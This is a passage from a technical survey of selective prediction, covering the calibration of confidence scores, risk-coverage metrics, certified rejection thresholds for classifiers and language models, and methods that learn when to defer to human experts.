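| None | 0.99, 0.95, 0.92 | 0.099 | 0 | 135 |
| Temperature scaling, T = 1.71 | 0.937, 0.849, 0.807 | 0.064 | 0 | 135 |
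| Platt scaling, a = 1.68, b = −3.51 | 0.986, 0.810, 0.646 | 0.024 | 200 | 95 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.98, 0.85, 0.60 | 0 | 200 | 95 |

Temperature scaling reduces the expected calibration error (ECE) by about a third but doesn't change which questions the system answers. It shrinks all the log-odds in the same proportion, although most of the overconfidence here is in the weakest group. The best single temperature leaves that group's confidence at 0.807, just above the threshold. ECE averages over the whole confidence scale, while the rejection rule only needs the score to be accurate near 1 − d.

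The more flexible methods can fit noise when data is limited. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), which made temperature scaling popular, found that it usually did best. For a 110-layer image classifier tested on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%, while isotonic regression reduced it to 5.0%. Matrix scaling, which extends Platt scaling with a separate weight for every pair of classes, raised it to 25.5%.

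Fitting even one parameter is a problem when the calibration set contains no errors. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, show that the best-fitting temperature is then zero, which makes the classifier completely certain of every answer. A set with no errors is probably too small, though complete certainty would be correct if the classifier never made errors on the task. The paper suggests forbidding temperatures below 1 so that scaling cannot make the classifier more confident.

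### What recalibration does to the ranking

Recalibration can add little information to a score. Platt scaling keeps the order of the cases whenever its slope a is positive. Isotonic regression never reverses the order of two cases, but it creates ties, and the score no longer determines which of the tied cases to reject first.

Temperature scaling never changes the order of the classes within a case, so the answers stay the same. Mattei and Loureiro prove that it is the only method applying a linear map to the logits for which this always holds. With two classes, it also preserves the order of the cases, but with three or more it may not, because the new score depends on how the remaining probability is divided. For example, suppose one case has probabilities 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20, and another has 0.58, 0.41 and 0.01. At T = 2 their top scores become 0.46 and 0.51, so the first case, which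 had the higher top score before scaling, is now rejected first.

This probably explains some of the disagreement about whether calibration helps selective prediction. Rabanser and Papernot cite one earlier study that found calibration can make rejection worse and another that found temperature scaling can improve it. They conclude that methods which only rescale a score rarely change how it ranks inputs, and so do little to close the gap to the ideal system. Closing that gap requires a score that uses more information about the input. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) deliberately uses the small reorderings by choosing the temperature that gives the best risk-coverage curve, regardless of the effect on calibration. This has no effect on scores such as the largest logit, because dividing every score by the same number does not change their order.

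Platt scaling and isotonic regression can change a model's answers if one applies them to each class separately and then picks the class with the highest corrected score. Guo and colleagues found that binning methods, including isotonic regression, tended to change answers in this way and reduce accuracy. Correcting only the score of the chosen answer leaves the answers unchanged.

### How far off current classifiers are

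Guo and colleagues found that the networks of 2017 were mostly overconfident. They suggested that this was because a large network can still reduce its training loss by becoming more confident once it classifies nearly all its training examples correctly.

Newer image classifiers can instead be underconfident. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared three recent designs with three older ones on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The recent ones were underconfident on ordinary test images. The recent ConvNeXt was right on 86.2% of images and had an ECE of 0.094, while an older Vision Transformer was right on 81.8% and had an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced these ECEs to 0.016 and 0.021, respectively. With a threshold fixed at 1 − d, underconfidence makes the system reject cases it should answer, and each rejection carries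 a penalty, as errors do.

*Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction* (2026) reports an extreme example, a text classifier whose scores all fell between 0.15 and 0.65, with an ECE of 0.515. At d = 0.2, the rule would have rejected every case. Recalibration reduced the ECE to 0.040 and spread the scores over the whole scale.

*Safety-Flag* (2026) found that language models acting as content moderators were overconfident, with best-fitting temperatures between 2.7 and 9.0. Fitting one temperature per model reduced the ECE of their token probabilities by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, but did not change the risk-coverage curve or the rates of false alarms and misses.

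So one can't assume that a system is overconfident or underconfident just because it is a neural network, or even a recent one. A correction fitted on one set of cases may also be wrong for the next. Hekler and colleagues corrupted the ImageNet pictures at five levels of severity. At the two worst levels, every recalibration method they tried made a recent network called EVA less calibrated than it was without correction. Temperature scaling added 0.034 to its ECE at the worst level.

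*Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI* (2026) reports a milder form of the same problem. Its classifiers were right on 98–99% of the validation scans and looked underconfident there, so the fitted temperatures were all below 1. These temperatures sharpened the probabilities too much on the harder test scans. ECE improved in eight of nine runs, but the Brier score stayed the same or got slightly worse.

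### Areas under the risk-coverage curve

To compare scores, researchers often summarize the whole risk-coverage curve in one number, most commonly AURC, the area under the curve. AURC is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. Traub and colleagues propose replacing it with AUGRC, which averages the generalized risk (wrong answers divided by all cases).

The choice of denominator changes how much a confident error counts. If a system ranks 20 answers from most to least confident, an error in the top answer adds 1 to the selective risk when the system answers one case, 1/2 when it answers two, and so on down to 1/20, for a total of 3.6. An error in the last answer adds 1/20 once, so the top error counts 72 times as much. Under generalized risk, each error adds 1/20 at every level of coverage that includes it, so the ratio is 20. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk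 for Calibration* (2025) gives the general weight of an error in AURC as −ln(1 − G(s)), where G(s) is the share of cases with a lower score. This weight grows without limit as the score approaches the top of the ranking.

AURC can give a better score to a system that is worse at both classifying and ranking. For example, out of 20 answers, a system that gets its 9th, 10th and 11th most confident ones wrong scores better than a system that gets only its most and least confident ones wrong.

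| System | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 90% | 0.50 | 0.182 | 0.050 |
| B | 85% | 0.47 | 0.116 | 0.079 |

On CIFAR-10, Traub and colleagues found that AURC favoured the score with lower accuracy and poorer ranking because the other score had a few confident errors. The misclassified images were ambiguous or mislabelled, so AURC may also magnify mistakes in the test data. In a comparison of 13 confidence scores on six datasets, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three scores on five of the datasets.

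AUGRC has a simple formula in terms of accuracy and AUROC:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) + ½ × (1 − accuracy)².

For two cases drawn at random, AUGRC is half the probability that both answers are wrong, or that one is wrong and has the higher confidence score. It improves whenever accuracy improves and the score's ranking of correct answers above wrong ones stays fixed, or the reverse.

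Still, AURC's ranking of system B above system A is right when d is below about 0.09. With the best threshold for each system at d = 0.2, A rejects one case and costs 1.2, while B rejects twelve and costs 2.4. At d = 0.05, A's best threshold rejects everything, at a cost of 1, while B answers its top eight cases without error and costs 0.6. Someone who knows the reject cost can compare the two systems at that cost instead of averaging over thresholds they won't use.

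Both areas are also independent of the threshold. In the 1,000-case example, the true chances and the scores of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.92 give the same risk-coverage curve and the same AUGRC, 0.031. But with the threshold at 0.8, the total loss is 95 with the true chances and 135 with the scores.

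## Learning when to reject from labelled data

Recalibration corrects the scores so that a threshold of 1 − d gives the right decisions. A designer who has labelled cases can instead keep the scores unchanged and search for a threshold that keeps the error rate under a target. The score then only has to rank cases well, because the guarantee comes from counting errors on those cases.

The designer holds out some labelled cases from training. For each candidate threshold, they count how many of these cases the system would answer and how many of those answers are wrong, then use the two counts to compute an upper confidence bound on the selective risk. They choose the threshold with the highest coverage among those whose bound meets the target.

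### How many labelled cases a guarantee takes

The observed error rate can't serve as the bound, because a small sample may be lucky. Suppose the system answers n of the held-out cases and gets k wrong. The exact upper bound, known as the Clopper–Pearson bound, is the error rate b that solves

Σ (j = 0 to k) C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ.

The left side is the chance of seeing k or fewer errors in n answers if the true error rate is b. The designer chooses δ, the acceptable chance that the bound is too low. For example, δ = 0.05 gives 95% confidence.

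With no errors, the equation reduces to (1 − b)ⁿ = δ. Certifying a risk of at most 1% at 95% confidence therefore takes 299 answers without an error, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. With one error it takes 473 answers, and with two it takes 628. Only answered cases count towards these totals, so a system with 50% coverage needs about twice as many labelled cases.

Six errors in 300 answers is an observed error rate of 2%, but the 95% upper bound on the true rate is 3.9%. For k errors in n answers, Hoeffding's inequality gives a simpler bound at confidence 1 − δ, k/n + √(ln(1/δ)/2n), which is valid but much looser at low error rates. For the same six errors it gives 9.1%, and certifying a rate of at most 1% with it would require 14,979 answers without an error.

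A designer who tries several thresholds is more likely to find one that looks safe only by chance. The usual correction divides δ by the number of thresholds, so that the chances of failure add up to at most δ. The table applies this correction to the 1,000-case example with three thresholds, so each bound uses 0.05/3 instead of 0.05. It assumes that a labelled sample of 1,000 contains exactly the expected number of errors.

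| Cases answered | Errors | Observed selective risk | Upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 10 | 2.0% | 3.8% |
| 800 | 55 | 6.9% | 9.0% |
| 1,000 | 135 | 13.5% | 16.0% |

The designer can answer 800 cases with a 10% risk target but only the first 500 with a 7% target, even though the observed risk for 800 is below 7%.

### Searching for the threshold

Geifman and El-Yaniv proposed an algorithm in 2017 that avoids testing every threshold. It takes a trained classifier, a confidence score, a target risk, δ and m labelled cases, and runs a binary search:

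1. Sort the labelled cases by confidence.
2. Use the score of the middle case in the current search range as the threshold.
3. Count the answers and errors at that threshold, and compute the exact bound with δ/⌈log₂ m⌉ in place of δ.
4. If the bound is below the target, continue with the lower thresholds, which give more coverage. Otherwise continue with the higher ones.
5. After ⌈log₂ m⌉ rounds, return the last threshold along with its bound.

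With 1,000 labelled cases there are ten rounds, so certifying an error rate of at most 1% at 95% confidence takes 528 answers without an error instead of 299. Dividing δ by 1,000, the number of possible thresholds, would raise that to 986.

The smaller correction isn't fully justified. The proof sketch treats each round's threshold as fixed in advance, but from the second round on, the threshold depends on labels the search has already used. The resulting error is probably small, and dividing δ by m would remove the problem.

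Another problem is that selective risk doesn't always fall as the threshold rises. If a system gives ten answers, one of them wrong, and then refuses one of the right ones, its selective risk rises from 10% to 11%. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) object that the binary search may therefore miss every threshold that meets the target. A user has to check the returned bound against the target, because the last threshold tried may not meet it.

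Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the algorithm on three image collections with δ = 0.001. In all 38 results they report, the error rate on separate test images was below the target. But their published bounds are too low for the confidence they claim. At the 1% target on CIFAR-10, the network answered about 3,911 of 5,000 labelled images and got about 31 wrong, for which the paper gives a bound of 0.99%. A network with a true risk of 0.99% would do that well about 12% of the time, far more than the 0.1% that δ allows. The formula in the paper gives a bound of about 1.5% for these counts.

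### Wrong answers among all cases

The bounds so far apply to selective risk. Other guarantees, easily mistaken for these, limit generalized risk, which is the number of wrong answers as a share of all cases. The two risks differ most when a system rejects many cases. For example, a system that answers 100 of 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong meets a 5% limit on generalized risk, even though half of its answers are wrong.

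Conformal abstention, the method of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, limits generalized risk. It chooses the lowest threshold at which

(wrong answers + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ target,

where n is now the number of all labelled cases, including those the system refuses. The added 1 allows for the possibility that the next case gets a wrong answer. A refusal counts as no loss, so raising the threshold can never increase the number of wrong answers, and the method needs no correction for trying many thresholds. For the 1,000-case example with a target of 6%, answering 800 cases gives 56/1,001, or 5.6%, which qualifies. But 6.9% of those 800 answers are wrong.

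The formula limits the share of wrong answers on average over possible calibration sets, so the threshold from a particular set may allow more wrong answers than the limit. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also give versions that hold with a chosen probability, but these require a larger safety margin.

They applied the method to Google's Gemini Pro. The model answered each question once, then produced ten more answers with some randomness. The score was the number of those ten that agreed with the first answer. On a dataset with long answers, using this score led to fewer refusals than using the probability the model assigned to its own text. On short trivia answers, the two did about equally well.

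Both guarantees also depend on how the answers are marked. Multiple-choice answers are simple to mark, but free text needs a rule for deciding whether an answer matches the reference. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues checked 100 long answers by hand and found that a common measure of word overlap had marked 45 of them incorrectly. Asking the language model to rate the similarity from 1 to 10, and requiring at least 7, reduced the number of marking errors to 4. They conclude that the true error rate on that dataset could still be up to 5 percentage points above the measured one on average, which is as large as many target error rates.

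### Certifying the answers of language models

Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, bound the error rate among answers, as Geifman and El-Yaniv did. Their method, CIC, accepts any uncertainty score. In theory, it fixes K candidate thresholds before looking at the labels and computes a Clopper–Pearson or Hoeffding bound for each, with failure probability δ/K. Among the thresholds whose bounds meet the target, it keeps the one that lets the model answer the most cases. If none qualifies, it reports that the target cannot be met.

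They tested seven open-weight language models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on CommonsenseQA, which is multiple-choice, and TriviaQA, which asks for free-text answers. The score was semantic entropy, which measures how widely ten sampled answers differ in meaning. They chose a threshold on half of each dataset and tested it on the other half, and repeated this for 100 random splits. The table gives some of the CommonsenseQA results with the Clopper–Pearson bound. The error rates and coverage are averages over the splits in which the method found a threshold.

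| Model | Error rate answering everything | Target | Splits with no threshold | Selective risk | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16.8% | 5% | 0 | 4.4% | 66.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16.8% | 10% | 0 | 9.2% | 86.5% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 27.1% | 5% | 0 | 4.1% | 39.1% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 27.1% | 10% | 0 | 9.0% | 60.8% |
| Vicuna-13B | 34.7% | 5% | 86 | 5.5% | 4.1% |
| Vicuna-13B | 34.7% | 10% | 0 | 7.1% | 13.2% |

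The choice of bound mattered a lot at the strictest target. On TriviaQA with a 5% target, the Hoeffding version found no threshold in any split for six of the seven models, while the Clopper–Pearson version found one in every split for four models.

Vicuna-13B exceeded the 5% target on average in the 14 splits where it got a threshold. This can happen even under a valid guarantee, because the guarantee counts a split with no threshold as a success, so the violations can be concentrated in the few splits that get one. Those splits are likely to have unusually easy calibration halves, which leaves the harder questions for the test half.

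The guarantee probably doesn't cover these experiments. Dong and Shinnou ran them with the full δ at every threshold and used the observed scores as candidates. They justify using the full δ by fixed-sequence testing, which allows it if one tests thresholds in a set order and stops at the first failure. Their algorithm, as written, continues after a failure and takes the largest threshold that passes. Stopping at the first failure would end the search immediately, because the first threshold accepts only one answer, which is too little data to certify anything useful. They also don't report the value of δ. The measured error rates suggest that the thresholds mostly worked, but the theorem applies only to the version with δ/K and preset thresholds.

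The TriviaQA results also show how much the share of questions a model can answer depends on how well the score ranks its answers. Qwen2.5-7B and OpenChat-3.5 had similar error rates when they answered everything, 12.5% and 11.8%. To meet the 5% target, Qwen2.5-7B could answer only 39% of the questions, while OpenChat-3.5 could answer 67%. Semantic entropy evidently separated right from wrong answers better for OpenChat. If a score can't rank answers at all, the selective risk stays at the overall error rate whatever the threshold, so a model could meet the target only by luck or by answering nothing.

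### Training the classifier and the rejector together

The methods described so far take a confidence score and choose a threshold. Other methods learn the reject function itself, because the cases with the lowest scores may not be the best ones to reject.

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) make the favourable assumption that some classifier in the chosen family makes no errors. Their strategy keeps every classifier in the family that fits the training data perfectly, and answers only where all of them agree. Suppose that a single weight limit separates small parcels from large ones, and that in the training data the heaviest small parcel weighs 3 kg and the lightest large one weighs 5 kg. Any limit between 3 and 5 kg fits, so the system refuses parcels in that range and answers the rest. If the assumption is true, the strategy never makes an error, and no other strategy with that guarantee can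 answer more. If the labels are noisy, there may be no classifier in the family that fits the data perfectly, and the strategy needs changing.

Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri (2016) return to Chow's fixed penalty for rejecting. They learn a classifier together with a second function that decides whether to answer, and look for the pair with the lowest average loss on the training data. Because this loss counts errors, it has sudden jumps that make it hard to minimize, so they minimize a convex upper bound on it instead.

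A separate reject function can help when the classifier's score leaves out information about which inputs are likely to be misclassified. In the earlier example, handwritten and printed addresses have the same score, so no threshold can reject only the handwritten ones, but a reject function that takes the image as input might learn to. If the true posteriors are known, Chow's rule is already optimal and a separate function can't improve on it.

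In *SelectiveNet*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019) extend joint training to deep networks, crediting Cortes and colleagues with proposing it first. They replace the reject cost with a target coverage. They argue that a network that will answer 70% of cases should concentrate on that 70%, just as a student who may skip half the exam questions does better by studying only half the topics.

SelectiveNet has a shared body with three outputs. One classifies the input, and another gives a selection value g between 0 and 1. The training loss for these two is

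(average of g × classification loss) / (average of g) + 32 × max(0, target coverage − average of g)².

The first term is a smooth version of selective risk, and the second penalizes the network for answering too rarely. The third output classifies every training image and contributes half of the loss. Without it, the network would select an easy subset before learning useful features, and overfit to it. After training, the designer uses held-out images, which don't need labels, to set the threshold on g that gives the target coverage.

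On CIFAR-10, SelectiveNet had a selective risk of 2.43% at 90% coverage, compared with 2.89% for a threshold on the largest softmax output of an ordinary network. That is about 41 fewer errors on the 9,000 test images accepted. At 70% coverage the figures were 0.32% and 0.42%.

Later comparisons have mostly not confirmed this advantage. *Towards Better Selective Classification* (2022) attributes the gains of such methods to the better classifier that their training happens to produce. It reports better results from keeping that classifier but using its ordinary classification scores to decide when to reject.

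*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024) compared 18 methods on 44 datasets of images and tables. Averaging the softmax outputs of several networks ranked first at every coverage level, and thresholding a single network's softmax output came close on average. Most differences between methods were not statistically significant, but SelectiveNet did significantly worse than the best methods at some coverage levels. Its reject function did not justify the extra computation, which includes training a new network for each target coverage.

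In their benchmark, Pugnana and colleagues trained on a single split of each dataset, tuned the methods that need a target coverage at only three coverage levels, and included no text. But the benchmark covers far more datasets than the four in the SelectiveNet paper. Unless designers have a specific reason to expect a flaw in the score, they would do better to threshold an ordinary classifier's score, or an ensemble's if the budget allows.

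The same benchmark tried Geifman and El-Yaniv's threshold search with different scores. The strictest target was a tenth of the error rate from always guessing the most common class. The averaged ensemble's error rate was about a third of that target, but one SelectiveNet variant averaged 1.8 times the target, and a method that learns to predict the classifier's loss averaged about three times. The search can be expected to exceed the target in some cases because it returns its last threshold whether or not that threshold passed.

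### When new cases differ from the labelled ones

All these guarantees assume that new cases come from the same source as the labelled ones. Pugnana and colleagues tested what happens when this assumption fails by giving image classifiers images of random pixels, which a good system should always reject. The best method, an ensemble that rejects when its members disagree, answered 15% of them on average when its threshold was set for 70% coverage, and 46% when it was set for 99%. For one dataset of tissue images, most methods answered nearly all of the random images.

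Language models face less extreme changes of the same kind. In *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026), one model defends an answer while a second challenges it, and the system gives the answer only if it survives unchanged. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the challenger answered 77% of the questions and got 84.2% of those right. That is about 24 errors in 152 answers, so the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 21.5%, compared with an observed 15.8%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test across many subjects, some weaker pairs of models were no more accurate, or even less accurate, on the answers that survived than on the others, so a bound from GPQA Diamond would have been useless there.

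Even when the cases come from the same source, the bound covers only the average error across the answered cases. Pugnana and colleagues studied seven two-class datasets in which the rarer class made up at most a quarter of the cases. At 70% coverage, 11 of the 18 methods refused the rarer class so often that its share of the answered cases fell by more than half. In lending, where the rarer class may be applicants who will default, such a system would meet its error target largely by answering the easy majority and leaving most of the risky applicants to someone else.

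## Learning to defer to another decision-maker

With a fixed reject cost, every rejection counts as equally bad. This suits a system that does nothing further with rejected cases, or sends them to someone who never makes mistakes. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, consider a model that passes cases to someone who can also be wrong, such as a judge or a doctor. The reject cost then depends on how likely that person is to get the case wrong, which varies from case to case.

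One of their examples is a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, but is poor at recognizing melanomas without pigment. With a fixed reject cost, the model would pass the suspicious cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognizing this kind of melanoma, the model should answer despite its uncertainty.

### The loss of the whole system

Call whoever receives the passed cases the expert. For case i, let sᵢ be 1 if the model defers and 0 if it answers. The loss of the model and the expert together is

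L = Σ [(1 − sᵢ) × (model's loss on case i) + sᵢ × (expert's loss on case i)].

Madras and colleagues write both terms as log-probabilities of the true label and negate the sum, which is equivalent. Training can change the model's predictions and which cases it defers, but not the expert.

Learning to reject uses the same sum with a fixed reject cost d in place of the expert's loss. Madras and colleagues prove that it is a special case of learning to defer. Add a fee c for each deferral, so that the second term becomes sᵢ × (expert's loss + c). If the expert has the same loss α on every case, the sum is

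L = Σ [(1 − sᵢ) × (model's loss on case i) + sᵢ × (α + c)].

This is the rejection loss with d = α + c. For any reject cost d, setting the fee to d − α makes the two losses equal for every model and every choice of deferrals, so the same model and deferrals minimize both. If the expert never errs, α is 0 and the reject cost equals the fee.

If a postal clerk has the same 5% chance of misreading every image, a fixed reject cost still leads to the best decisions, because the clerk's expected loss is constant even though the actual loss is 0 on most images and 1 on a few. Adding a fee of 0.05 for the clerk's time to the expected loss of 0.05 gives a reject cost of 0.10.

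### The ideal deferral rule

The best rule again comes from comparing expected losses on a single case. Suppose every error costs 1. Let m(x) be the model's chance of being right on input x, and let q(x) be the expert's. Answering has an expected loss of 1 − m(x), and deferring has an expected loss of 1 − q(x) + c. So the system should defer when

q(x) − c > m(x).

Mozannar and Sontag (2020) prove the version of the rule without a fee in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*. If q(x) is the same for every input, the rule reduces to Chow's, with the threshold at q − c.

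A model might face 200 cases, any of which it can defer to an expert without penalty. On 100 of them, the model has a 0.70 chance of being right and the expert has a 0.60 chance. On the other 100, the model has a 0.90 chance and the expert has a 0.99 chance.

| Policy | Errors in the first 100 | Errors in the second 100 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model answers everything | 30 | 10 | 40 |
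| The expert answers everything | 40 | 1 | 41 |
| Defer if the model's confidence is below 0.8 | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Defer if the expert is more likely to be right | 30 | 1 | 31 |

The threshold of 0.8 produces more errors than the model or the expert would make alone, because it sends the expert the cases that the expert handles badly. No other threshold on the model's confidence reduces the total to 31 errors, since any threshold that defers the 0.90 cases also defers the 0.70 ones. Deferring the 0.90 cases is worthwhile as long as the fee for each deferral is below 0.09.

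The expert often has information that the model lacks. The best possible reader of the smudged digit in the first example has a 0.6 chance of being right from the image alone, but a clerk who can see the rest of the address might have a 0.95 chance. Here q(x) is the clerk's average accuracy over all addresses in which such a digit could appear.

The rule needs good estimates of both probabilities. Suppose the designer knows m(x) exactly but estimates the expert's accuracy by its overall average, which is 0.795 in this example. Like a constant confidence score, that estimate is calibrated but is the same for every case. The system therefore defers the cases where m(x) is 0.70 and keeps those where it is 0.90, which results in 50 errors in total. The estimate has to vary with the input as the expert's real accuracy does.

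If both estimates are too high by the same amount, comparing them still gives the correct result. But there is little reason to expect equal errors, because one estimate describes the classifier and the other comes from a record of someone's past decisions.

### Thresholds or a learned gate

Madras and colleagues describe two ways to build a deferring model for yes-or-no questions. The first, post-hoc thresholding, adds two thresholds to a trained model that scores each case between 0 and 1. The system answers "no" below the lower threshold and "yes" above the upper one, and defers in between. The team tried 1,000 random combinations of thresholds and kept the one with the lowest system loss on labelled cases. Because that loss includes the expert's errors, the thresholds move closer together when the expert is poor, and the system defers less.

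The second method trains the model and a deferral gate together. The gate is a neural network that takes the input as well as the model's score and returns a probability π of deferring. The training loss for a case is its expected system loss,

(1 − π) × (model's loss) + π × (expert's loss).

The team estimated this by drawing "defer" at random with probability π and "answer" otherwise. They used a smooth approximation of the draw so that gradient descent could adjust the gate. After training, the system defers whenever π is above 0.5.

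Only the gate can adapt to an expert who is reliable on some groups and unreliable on others. Suppose a judge predicts well for older defendants and badly for younger ones, and the model gives a 25-year-old and a 50-year-old the same score of 0.5. The thresholds depend only on the score, so they treat both defendants alike. The gate also takes age as an input, so it can defer the 50-year-old's case to the judge and leave the 25-year-old's to the model.

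### Tests with simulated experts

The team tested both methods on two datasets. COMPAS contains records of criminal defendants, with 7,718 training and 3,309 test cases, and the task was to predict whether a defendant would reoffend. Heritage Health contains insurance records, with 46,769 training and 20,044 test cases, and the task was to predict whether a patient had a Charlson Index above zero, which indicates serious illnesses that affect survival.

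Neither dataset included decisions by real judges or doctors, so the team trained a second neural network to act as the expert and gave it an extra input that the model didn't have. On COMPAS this input was whether the defendant had reoffended violently, and on Heritage Health it was the patient's main condition. The simulated expert had an error rate of 24% on COMPAS, compared with 29% for an ordinary model, and 16% on Heritage Health, compared with 21%.

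They tried three kinds of expert. The first was accurate but trained without regard to fairness. The second was trained in a way that encouraged different error rates for different groups, by race on COMPAS and by age on Heritage Health. They made the third inconsistent by flipping the accurate expert's predictions with 30% probability for defendants below the average age on COMPAS and for male patients on Heritage Health.

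If the COMPAS expert started with the same 24% error rate in both age groups, flipping 30% of its predictions for younger defendants raised its error rate for them to 0.24 × 0.7 + 0.76 × 0.3 = 39.6%. The model's 29% error rate is between the expert's rates for the two groups, so an ideal system would lean towards the expert for older defendants and the model for younger ones.

With the inconsistent expert, the model that learned to defer was more accurate at every deferral rate than a model trained with a fixed penalty for rejecting. The best deferring models also outperformed the expert alone and the ordinary model alone. Roughly the first 40% of the cases they deferred improved the system's accuracy. For the rejecting model, the first 10% of cases passed to the expert were hardly more useful than the last 10%. The deferring model passed more cases from the group where the expert was reliable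 and fewer from the other, as the ideal rule requires.

For the other two experts, the team added a penalty for unequal error rates between groups. Learning to defer gave the better trade-off between accuracy and fairness with both. Most of the advantage was in fairness when the expert was accurate. With the biased expert, the system deferred less often overall and at different rates for the two groups, which offset some of the bias.

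These results show that the method can use differences in an expert's reliability, but the tests made those differences easy to find. Age and sex were among the model's inputs, so the gate could use them to identify the group with flipped predictions. A real judge's mistakes may depend on tiredness or on details missing from the data.

The extra COMPAS input also partly reveals the outcome. A defendant who reoffended violently has by definition reoffended, so the simulated expert was given the answer for those defendants. No judge has that information when deciding on bail. The 5-point advantage over the model is therefore weak evidence of how much a real judge would add.

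### A loss function that leads to the ideal rule

Like Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri's method for rejection, deferral methods minimize a smoother substitute for the number of errors. A substitute is consistent if minimizing it over all possible functions gives the same decisions as the ideal rule.

Mozannar and Sontag extend the loss that Madras and colleagues used to more than two classes and show that the extended loss isn't consistent. This loss measures the classifier by log loss, which also penalizes uncertainty, but the expert by error rate. In a two-class case where the model has a 0.70 chance of being right and the expert 0.60, a model that reports 0.70 has an expected log loss of −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3 = 0.61. The expert's expected error is 0.40, so minimizing the loss means deferring to the expert, even though the model is more accurate.

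On CIFAR-10, the same mismatch had the opposite effect. The classifier's loss on its training images fell toward zero while the expert's did not change, and the system learned never to defer.

Their own loss treats "defer" as one more class. The network has an output for each real class and one for deferring, and all of them go through a single softmax. With p(y) for the softmax output on the true class and p(defer) for the one on deferring, the loss is

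−log p(y) − [expert is right] × log p(defer),

where the bracket is 1 if the expert got the case right and 0 otherwise. The first term rewards the network for recognizing the class, and the second rewards it for deferring when the expert is right.

At a given input, the expected loss puts a weight on each log term. The weight on class k is its posterior P(k | x), and the weight on deferring is q(x). The weights sum to 1 + q(x). A weighted sum of this kind is smallest when the outputs are proportional to the weights, so the best outputs are

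p(k) = P(k | x) / (1 + q(x)) and p(defer) = q(x) / (1 + q(x)).

The denominators are equal, so p(defer) is the largest output exactly when q(x) exceeds every class posterior. In the case where the model's top posterior is 0.70 and the expert has a 0.60 probability of being correct, the outputs are 0.438 and 0.188 for the two classes and 0.375 for deferring, so the system answers. When those probabilities are 0.90 and 0.99, the class outputs are 0.452 and 0.050 and the output for deferring is 0.497, so the system defers.

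Consistency guarantees the right decisions only for a model that can represent any function and has unlimited data. Mozannar and Sontag ran a simulation with linear classifiers, which were too simple to fit all the cases. Training with the consistent loss did no better than training a classifier and a predictor of the expert's accuracy separately and comparing their confidences. A modified loss, which did not train the classifier on cases the expert got right, raised accuracy by 6.4 percentage points on average, even though the modification makes the loss inconsistent. Accuracy rose because the simple classifier could mainly fit the cases where the expert needs help.

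*Who Should Predict?* (2023) proves that finding the best linear classifier and linear deferral rule together is computationally hard, and that earlier methods fail in this setting. It proposes an exact but computationally demanding algorithm and a new substitute loss. The loss is designed for realizable consistency, which means that minimizing it finds an error-free pair of classifier and deferral rule if the chosen family contains one. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) points out that several losses for choosing among many experts still lack this property because they build on earlier losses that lack it.

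Training the two parts together also saves data. With 2,000 CIFAR-10 training images and a simulated expert who knew five of the ten classes, Mozannar and Sontag's system was right on 70.1% of test images, compared with 62.3% for two separately trained networks.

Another experiment simulated an expert from real human answers, using a dataset in which about fifty people had labelled each image. This expert was right on 95.2% of all images but only 91.0% of cat images. The jointly trained system was right on 96.3% while deferring about half the images. The separately trained networks reached 95.1%, no better than asking the expert every time.

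Deferral can also make a system less fair than either the classifier or the expert alone. In a test on detecting offensive tweets, Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often a system wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English than other tweets. The gap was 0.226 for the classifier and 0.03 for the simulated expert, but 0.449 when the system chose between them by comparing separately trained confidences.

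### Estimating how often the expert is right

A system trained with Mozannar and Sontag's loss learns whether the model or the expert is more likely to be right, but a hospital may also want to know the probability that the expert will be wrong. If, after training, the hospital introduces a fee for deferring, it needs to know how much more likely the expert is to be right than the model.

Solving p(defer) = q/(1 + q) for q gives

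q = p(defer) / (1 − p(defer)).

Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, noticed that this estimate of the expert's chance of being right exceeds 1 whenever p(defer) is above a half. For example, a p(defer) of 0.52 gives an estimate of 108%. A perfectly trained network would never output a p(defer) that high, but the softmax allows it.

They trained a network on CIFAR-10 with a simulated expert who was right 75% of the time on five classes and 20% on the others. The estimated probability that the expert was right was above 1 for 39.4% of the test images. Capping those values at 1 treats the expert as certain to be right on images where the true chance is at most 75%, and the expected calibration error (ECE) was still 7.6%.

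Their alternative treats each output as a separate yes-or-no prediction instead of making all the outputs sum to 1. One output is for whether the image shows a cat, another for whether it shows a dog, and the last for whether the expert will be right. A function maps each output to a number between 0 and 1, so the last number is itself the estimate of q(x). They prove that this loss is also consistent. It reduced the ECE to 3.0%, and the system's accuracy stayed about the same or improved slightly. In a second test, on photographs of skin lesions, the system's predictions of the simulated expert's error rates were also much closer to the real rates.

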